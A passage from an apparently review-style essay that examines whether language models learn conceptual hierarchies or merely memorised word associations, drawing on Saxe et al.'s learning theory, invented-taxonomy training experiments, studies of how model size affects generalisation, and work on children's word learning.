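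*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in networks trained on arbitrary facts. The data described a tree with one root and many long, separate branches. The network learned which points were next to each other and was trained on complete paths from the root for some branches. Given the end point of another branch, it then had to write out the path from the root.

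If the network had stored only a table of neighbours, it would have had to trace the path back from the end point, one neighbour at a time, before it could write the first step from the root. Training gave it no help with the intermediate steps, and learning such a long chain should be extremely hard. Yet the network succeeded even on very large trees. It had arranged the points in its internal space so that those on the same branch were close together, including points that had never appeared side by side in training. In smaller experiments, networks trained only on neighbouring pairs also formed such arrangements.

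Noroozizadeh and colleagues cannot fully explain why this happens, since a simple table would fit the training data just as well and is easier to find. Their tasks are purely symbolic, and they describe results for similar reasoning in ordinary language as mixed. An arrangement of this kind is also approximate and may suggest links between unrelated things. Still, the result suggests that learning from pairs of words is not the same as memorising them.

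### The argument from statistical origin

The case against concepts can now be put as an argument:

1. The hierarchy in a language model's vectors comes from how often words occur together.
2. How often words occur together is a surface property of text.
3. A structure that comes from surface properties is itself only a surface pattern.
4. So the hierarchy in the model's vectors is not conceptual.

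Nava and Wyart do not argue this. They conclude that the arrangement may be useful to a model but did not arise for that reason. Premise 1 is plausible for output vectors but much less certain for the middle layers. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and there are two ways to defend it.

One defence of the memorised-association view is that co-occurrence counts fully explain the hierarchy, leaving nothing for concepts to explain. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) discuss arguments of this type about machine minds in general in *Deflating Deflationism*. They reply that such arguments work only if the two explanations compete, and often they do not. An account of a person's neurons does not normally show that the person has no beliefs. Similarly, an account of how a structure arose may be compatible with it now working as a concept.

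They also complain that explanations such as "it was trained to predict the next token" fit any behaviour after the fact and predict none of it. That is a fair criticism of many sceptics, but not of Nava and Wyart, whose theory predicts which splits will appear and in what order, so the sceptic's position is stronger here than usual. But the theory predicts only where words will lie, not whether a model that has just read that a wug is a robin will infer that a wug has feathers. On that point it does not compete with an explanation in terms of concepts.

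The other defence is that concepts require a certain kind of history, such as contact with the things themselves, which text does not provide. Grzankowski and colleagues object that cognitive science has not established which histories are necessary. People also learn partly from word statistics. *Lexical Leveraging in Novel Word Learning* gives the example of a child who might infer that lychees are like strawberries from hearing both words with "juicy", "eat" and "kitchen". In an experiment the paper describes, adults heard new words in sentences with familiar words from a single category, and later chose pictures from that category as the new words' meanings.

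Matlen, Fisher and Godwin (2015), in *The influence of label co-occurrence and semantic similarity on children’s inductive generalization*, tested the effect of co-occurrence directly. Four-year-olds coloured pictures for seven and a half minutes while a recording repeated pairs of words such as "dolphin, whale" and "sofa, couch". The children were then told, for example, that a dolphin "has omat inside" and asked whether a whale or a seal had it too. They chose the closer relative 67% of the time. The rate was 55% among children who had heard the same words in other combinations and 53% among those who had heard no recording, and neither rate was clearly better than guessing.

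In a second experiment, some children heard pairs that were less alike in meaning, such as "seal, whale". They then learned that a seal had some property and had to choose between the whale and the dolphin. They chose the whale 49% of the time, so hearing the words together made no difference.

Both sides can use these results. A few minutes of exposure to word co-occurrence made children's inferences follow categories more closely, without teaching them any new facts about dolphins, so an inference can be about categories even if it has a statistical origin. A sceptic can answer that co-occurrence helped only when the children already knew that the two things were alike, and that they had learned this partly from pictures, toys and animals. A model trained only on text has no such independent source. Each group had only 16 to 21 children, and longer training might have changed the second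 result.

### What the structure represents and whether the model uses it

A sceptic who gives up premise 3 can still ask whether the vectors for "bird" and "fish" represent kinds of animals or only patterns in the use of the two words. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a match between a model's internal structure and the world does not settle this, because such matches are easy to find. Distances in the activity of a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog's brain would not represent asteroids.

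If text mirrors the world, a model that mirrors text will also mirror the world as a side effect, even if only the match with text helps it predict words. This is the sceptic's best reply, and it fits well with the results of Nava and Wyart, who trace the arrangement of the vectors to word counts.

According to Williams, a structure represents something only if the model uses the structure and the model's success depends on how well the structure matches that thing. What counts as success depends on training. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and people kept writing "Warsaw" for a while, a model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw". A model also trained to give true answers would fail if it gave that answer. Training a model to give true answers therefore does more to encourage structures that match the world and not just the text.

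This gives people who think models have concepts a reply that does not depend on where the structure came from. If changing a model's animal direction changes what it infers about animals, and those inferences are better when the direction matches what animals are actually like, then the direction functions as a concept. Interventions on hidden states have partly met the first condition, since they can change a model's judgements about category membership. However, nobody has shown that the directions in Nava and Wyart's theory are responsible for those changes.

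To test the second condition, Williams proposes using cases where word counts and facts point to different answers. "Australia", for example, probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, Canberra. Researchers could shift a model's internal arrangement towards the facts in one run and towards the word counts in another, and see which shift improves its answers more. Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They moved hidden states for cities away from the correct latitude and longitude, and the models became much worse at naming each city's country. But they did not compare this with a shift towards the word counts.

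Whales would be a good test case for taxonomies. They are mammals, but they live in the sea, so writing about them shares much of its vocabulary with writing about sharks. If moving the vector for "whale" towards other mammals improved a model's answers about lungs and milk, but moving it towards the words that most often accompany "whale" did not, the model would be relying on what kind of animal a whale is and not only on how people write about whales.

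## Training models on invented categories

Researchers can only estimate what a model has read, and its training text may state thousands of times that whales have lungs. To remove this uncertainty, some researchers invent things, their properties and sentences about them, and then train a model on those sentences. They therefore know every pairing of thing and property the model has seen. If the model gives a high probability to a pairing it has not seen, it cannot have memorised that pairing.

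COMPS only partly rules out memorised associations, because its made-up words, such as "wug", are new names for familiar animals such as robins, and nobody has a full record of what a model has read about them. If researchers invent the categories too, they know what the model has read about them and can also watch the categories form during training.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

The theory behind these experiments comes from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), which analysed a simple network that receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to output its properties. The network has one hidden layer, and each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, so the researchers could calculate exactly how it learns.

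Their example uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose that all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, divides this table of items and properties into patterns, much as the eigenvectors in Nava and Wyart's theory divide the co-occurrence table. Each pattern has a strength s. Here it is 2.65 (√7) for what all four items have in common, 1.73 (√3) for animals against plants, and 1 each for canary against salmon and oak against rose. The time the network needs to learn a pattern is approximately:

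t = (τ/s) · ln(s/ε)

ε is the small strength that each pattern has at the start, and τ sets the pace of learning. If ε is 0.001, the network learns what all the items share by 3.0τ, the split between animals and plants by 4.3τ, and the two finer splits by 6.9τ. It learns them in this order because each layer's weights change in proportion to what the other layer has already learned, so a strong pattern speeds up its own learning. A network without a hidden layer learns each pattern in τ · ln(s/ε), which is between 6.9τ and 7.9τ for all of them.

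For a while, the network distinguishes animals from plants but not canaries from salmon. During this period it gives salmon a score of about 0.5 for flying, even though the training data always marked flying as false for salmon. The score falls to zero once the network learns to distinguish the two animals. Saxe and colleagues compare these errors with children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

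The theory also covers property induction. If the network learns that item i has a new property, and its other knowledge stays fixed, it extends the property to item j with a strength of:

(hᵢ · hⱼ) / ‖hᵢ‖²

where h is an item's hidden state. Suppose the new property belongs to canaries. A network that has not yet separated canaries from salmon extends it to salmon at full strength (1.0) and to oaks at 0.21. After the finer split, the figures are 0.37 and 0.14. Generalisation therefore narrows as the network learns more distinctions.

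### The same order in language models

Text is messier than a table of properties, but small transformers trained on it seem to learn in the same order. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the theory to next-word prediction and reports that a two-layer transformer distinguished animals from plants before it learned finer features. This order is expected, since broad distinctions are also the strongest patterns in word co-occurrence.

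In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained 100 tiny transformers on an invented language. The core of each sentence has one word from each of four categories, always in the same order. The last category has 40 words, split into two groups of 20, each of which is split into two groups of 10. The preceding word determines which group of 10 can follow. On average, the models learned the category of 40 first, then the groups of 20, and finally the groups of 10.

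After 15,000 steps, one model's 40 most probable endings for a sentence were the 40 words of the last category, but words from the four groups were mixed together in the ranking. The model ranked some endings that never occurred in that context above others that did. A model that began by memorising would have ranked all the endings it had seen above those it had not. But these models had little capacity to memorise, because they represented each word by only four numbers.

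Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked for the same order in GPT-2 small, a much larger model that learned from real text. The verbs "give" and "go" can both come before "to the", but people give things to recipients and go to places. The model began to treat these two classes of verb differently about 50 training steps before it began to distinguish the verbs within each class. For another pair of classes, both changes started together. A simple program that only counted which words followed each verb showed the opposite order, with differences between individual verbs appearing first. The result makes it unlikely that language models have to memorise how each word behaves before they can generalise, although it concerns classes of verbs rather than a taxonomy of animals.

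### Eight invented things

*Latent Taxonomies* (October 2026) combines an invented taxonomy with real language models. The researchers took partly trained models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo 2, and continued their training on the usual text. They mixed in sentences about eight invented things with names such as "bisder" and "ruper". The sentences never mention categories. Each one pairs a thing with a property, as in "bisder chubbles bragely", so the categories exist only in the pattern of which things share which properties:

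```
                 2 properties
               /              \
       2 properties        2 properties
        /       \           /       \
     2 prop.  2 prop.    2 prop.  2 prop.
      /  \     /  \       /  \     /  \
     1    2   3    4     5    6   7    8
```

Each thing has the two properties of each of the three categories above it, six in all. Things 1 and 2 are siblings, so they share all six. Thing 1 shares four properties with thing 3 and two with thing 5.

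Suppose bisder is thing 1 and ruper is thing 2. The researchers gave bisder an extra test property, "chubbles bragely", and withheld it from ruper. As controls, they gave each of the other six things its own extra property, such as "chubbles rourly". They then tested whether the model rates ruper as more likely to chubble bragely, like its sibling, than to chubble rourly, like a more distant relative.

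The models could not answer this from memory, because no sentence gave ruper either property. Direct co-occurrence would not help either, because the extra properties appeared in a separate passage and ruper had no extra properties, so its name never appeared alongside any of them. The researchers also compared only the adverbs after a shared verb, and matched them for token length.

They summarise the result as the induction advantage:

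advantage = log p(test property | ruper) − average of log p(control property | ruper)

In a made-up example, a model gives the test property "bragely" a probability of 0.08 after "ruper chubbles", three of the control adverbs 0.02 each and the other three 0.005 each. The natural logarithm of 0.08 is −2.53, and the average logarithm for the controls is −4.61, so the advantage is 2.08. This means "bragely" is about eight times as probable as a typical control (e^2.08). If the categories had no effect on the model's predictions, the advantage would be close to zero. The researchers averaged the advantage over 12 sentence templates, ten of which had not appeared in training.

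### How the properties spread

The invented sentences made up about 2% to 4% of the text during the first 5,000 training steps. In both Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, the test property became most probable for bisder, which had that property in the training text, and less probable for ruper. The control properties stayed clearly less probable for ruper than the test property. The order was the same with much larger batches, in which the invented sentences made up about 0.1% of the text or less, but the models learned more slowly.

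When the researchers removed the shared properties, the difference between the test property and the controls disappeared. The models were still trained on bisder's test property, but nothing now marked ruper as related to bisder. The generalisation from one sibling to the other must therefore have depended on the shared properties.

As Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts, the hidden states of two things became more similar the more specific the category they shared. The researchers then grouped the eight things by the similarity of their hidden states, first into pairs and then into pairs of pairs. This recovered the whole tree from OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it from Pythia 160M, but not from either model before the training. Although the method always produces a balanced tree, there are 315 ways to arrange eight things in one, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck.

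Models that had more ordinary training before being trained on the invented things generally showed a larger induction advantage. Since the earlier text contained nothing about bisders, the models must have learned something more general from it, perhaps how sentences assign properties to things.

After the invented sentences stopped, both the memorised facts and the induction faded within a few hundred steps of ordinary training. The categories lasted no longer than the individual facts. In another experiment, the researchers taught a model one taxonomy and then a second that regrouped the same names. The model lost the first taxonomy and learned the second less well than a model that had never seen the first.

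Models could also apply the categories to properties introduced in a prompt, but examples in the prompt could override the categories. The researchers trained two models with about a billion parameters on the shared properties alone, then introduced the test and control properties in the prompt. The models extended the test property to the sibling, as they had when they learned it in training. When the prompt instead contained examples that implied a different grouping, the models followed the prompt after a few repetitions. This is useful if a company has reorganised its products since the model's training, but a misleading prompt can override a correct taxonomy just as easily.

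### Weaker induction in larger models

Larger models showed less induction after training on the same amount of invented text. Among the Pythia models, the advantage was strongest in the smallest, with 70 million parameters, and tended to shrink as size increased to 2.8 billion, the largest tested. It was also smaller in OLMo 2 7B than in OLMo 2 1B.

The researchers suggest that larger models memorise each fact so quickly that grouping the things into categories is less useful. A smaller model may not be able to store every pairing fast enough, so it would be easier to learn what the members of a category have in common. Among the Pythia models, the larger ones did memorise the facts faster, and their induction advantage was already lower over the first 1,000 steps.

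That fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because size could affect both memorisation and induction without one causing the other. The models also differed in learning rate, since each kept the one from its original training run. A better comparison would match the models by how well they had memorised the facts rather than by the number of training steps. The researchers report looking for the tree in the hidden states of only two models, Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, so it would also help to have that analysis for the larger models. If OLMo 2 7B had the tree too, it would have the categories but extend fewer properties along them.

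*Latent Taxonomies* calls induction "correct" when it follows the tree, but it is not obvious that a good predictor should make such inductions here. The models read about ruper in thousands of batches without once reading that it chubbles bragely. A model could reasonably learn from this that the property belongs to bisder alone, which would be a correct prediction of the training text. Larger models may simply have learned this faster. In ordinary text, the absence of any mention of a property is weaker evidence, because writers leave out much that is obvious.

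A model also scores higher on this measure if it fails to distinguish closely related categories. Bisder and ruper are like monkeys and apes, and the test property is like a tail. A model that readily extends the tail from monkeys to apes gets a high induction advantage, although it has missed the feature that separates them. A larger model that quickly learns which sibling has which property, and extends the property less, may therefore be worse at using the hierarchy but better at learning distinguishing features.

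### Other evidence on model size

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, also found that small models generalised where larger ones memorised. They trained four models to add and subtract single digits, but withheld the four problems that combine 5 and 7. A model with only 1,460 parameters solved all four, while three larger models, with up to 10.6 million parameters, solved none. But four problems are a small test, and the small model had not learned arithmetic. When the numbers went up to 19, it solved none of the new additions and about 5% of the subtractions.

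A second experiment by Wang's group, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, gives a clearer picture of the trade-off. Their invented language has six categories of ten words. Five always appear in the same order, and the sixth comes either before or after them. A model that had learned these rules perfectly, but memorised no sentences, would treat all 2 × 10⁶ possible sentences as equally probable. Each would then cost:

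log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits

A loss below 20.93 bits on a sentence from the training data must therefore reflect memory of particular word combinations. At first, the loss on both seen and unseen combinations fell towards this figure in all three models. Both stayed close to it in the smallest model, but in the largest, the loss on seen combinations then fell below it while the loss on unseen ones rose. By the end, the largest model gave almost every seen sentence a higher probability than the unseen sentences in the sample.

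Nanda and colleagues' addition network went through these stages in the reverse order, but its training penalised large parameters, and Wang and colleagues' training did not. Wang and colleagues also trained for about 128 passes through a million sentences. Each combination of five words appeared in 20 of those sentences, so the largest model was trained on each combination more than 2,500 times. The experiment shows that long repetition can destroy a generalisation that a model has already formed, but few facts in ordinary training text recur so often and so uniformly.

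Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, found the opposite effect of size. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two artificial tasks. In one task, 100 arbitrary tokens have a hidden ranking, and the model has to compare two of them. The researchers trained the models on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and tested them on the other half. The larger models learned the task from much rarer examples and did better on both the trained and the unseen pairs.

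Huang and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. Training on ordinary text changes a small model's parameters in ways that interfere with what it has just learned about the ranking, so it has to start again when the next examples arrive. A larger model retains more between examples and can build on it. In their view, memorising particular cases for longer can help a model find what the cases have in common.

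The two findings on size may both be right, because the experiments differed in how easily models could forget or memorise the training material. In *Latent Taxonomies*, the invented sentences appeared in every batch during the first half of training, so small models had almost no time to forget them. The models also had only 55 facts to memorise, 48 from giving eight things six shared properties and seven from the test and control properties. The ranking task had 5,000 training pairs, which are harder to memorise one by one. Similarly, *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that memorisation of individual examples grows with the amount of data up to a point, then declines as general knowledge takes its place.

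Comparing models at a fixed amount of data can also mislead if generalisation arrives suddenly. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) further trained GPT-2 small on invented facts about relations and tested whether it could infer inverse relations. Accuracy was 35% after 20,000 examples, 38% after 30,000 and 99% after 50,000. If larger models need more examples before such a jump, a comparison at 30,000 would make them look incapable of something they would learn with more data. *Latent Taxonomies* acknowledges this possibility but did not vary the amount of data and model size together.

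A model can also keep a generalisation after memorising answers that contradict it. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes models trained on problems with some wrong answers. After the models memorised the wrong answers, their early layers still computed the right ones, and later layers overwrote them. The larger models in *Latent Taxonomies* might likewise represent bisder and ruper as related in their middle layers but give the test property a low probability in the output.

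### A larger invented hierarchy

The trees in *Latent Taxonomies* are tiny and perfectly balanced, and they have no exceptions like the penguin, a bird that cannot fly. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026 probably have. The invented sentences were also repeated unusually close together. When the researchers spaced them further apart, the models failed to learn even the facts stated in them.

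In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues used a more realistic hierarchy. They took 110 categories of animals and objects, with their real properties and relations, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". They wrote 2,200 short documents about these renamed categories and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, either as further training data or in the prompt.

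Unlike *Latent Taxonomies*, these documents state category membership outright. The researchers could therefore test inheritance directly, by checking whether a model trained on "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony" would infer that gruds are rony. The wrong answers used words that appeared in true statements about other things, so the model could not succeed by picking a familiar phrase.

After further training, the model did better than chance at reversing relations, such as going from "gruds are a type of abmes" to "abmes include gruds". It did better on both reversals and inheritance when the documents were in the prompt. However, much of this success may have come from overlapping clues. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a model can guess that eagles are birds from a statement that eagles have wings, without reversing any statement about birds.

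For some categories, they removed most such clues by stating only each one's parent, so a model had to infer everything else through inheritance. Questions about these categories remained very difficult after further training, and putting the documents in the prompt hardly helped. In *Latent Taxonomies*, by contrast, each thing shared six properties with its sibling, and the training text repeated them thousands of times. Models there could generalise from accumulated similarity, whereas a model given only a category's parent has to rely on a single statement of membership.
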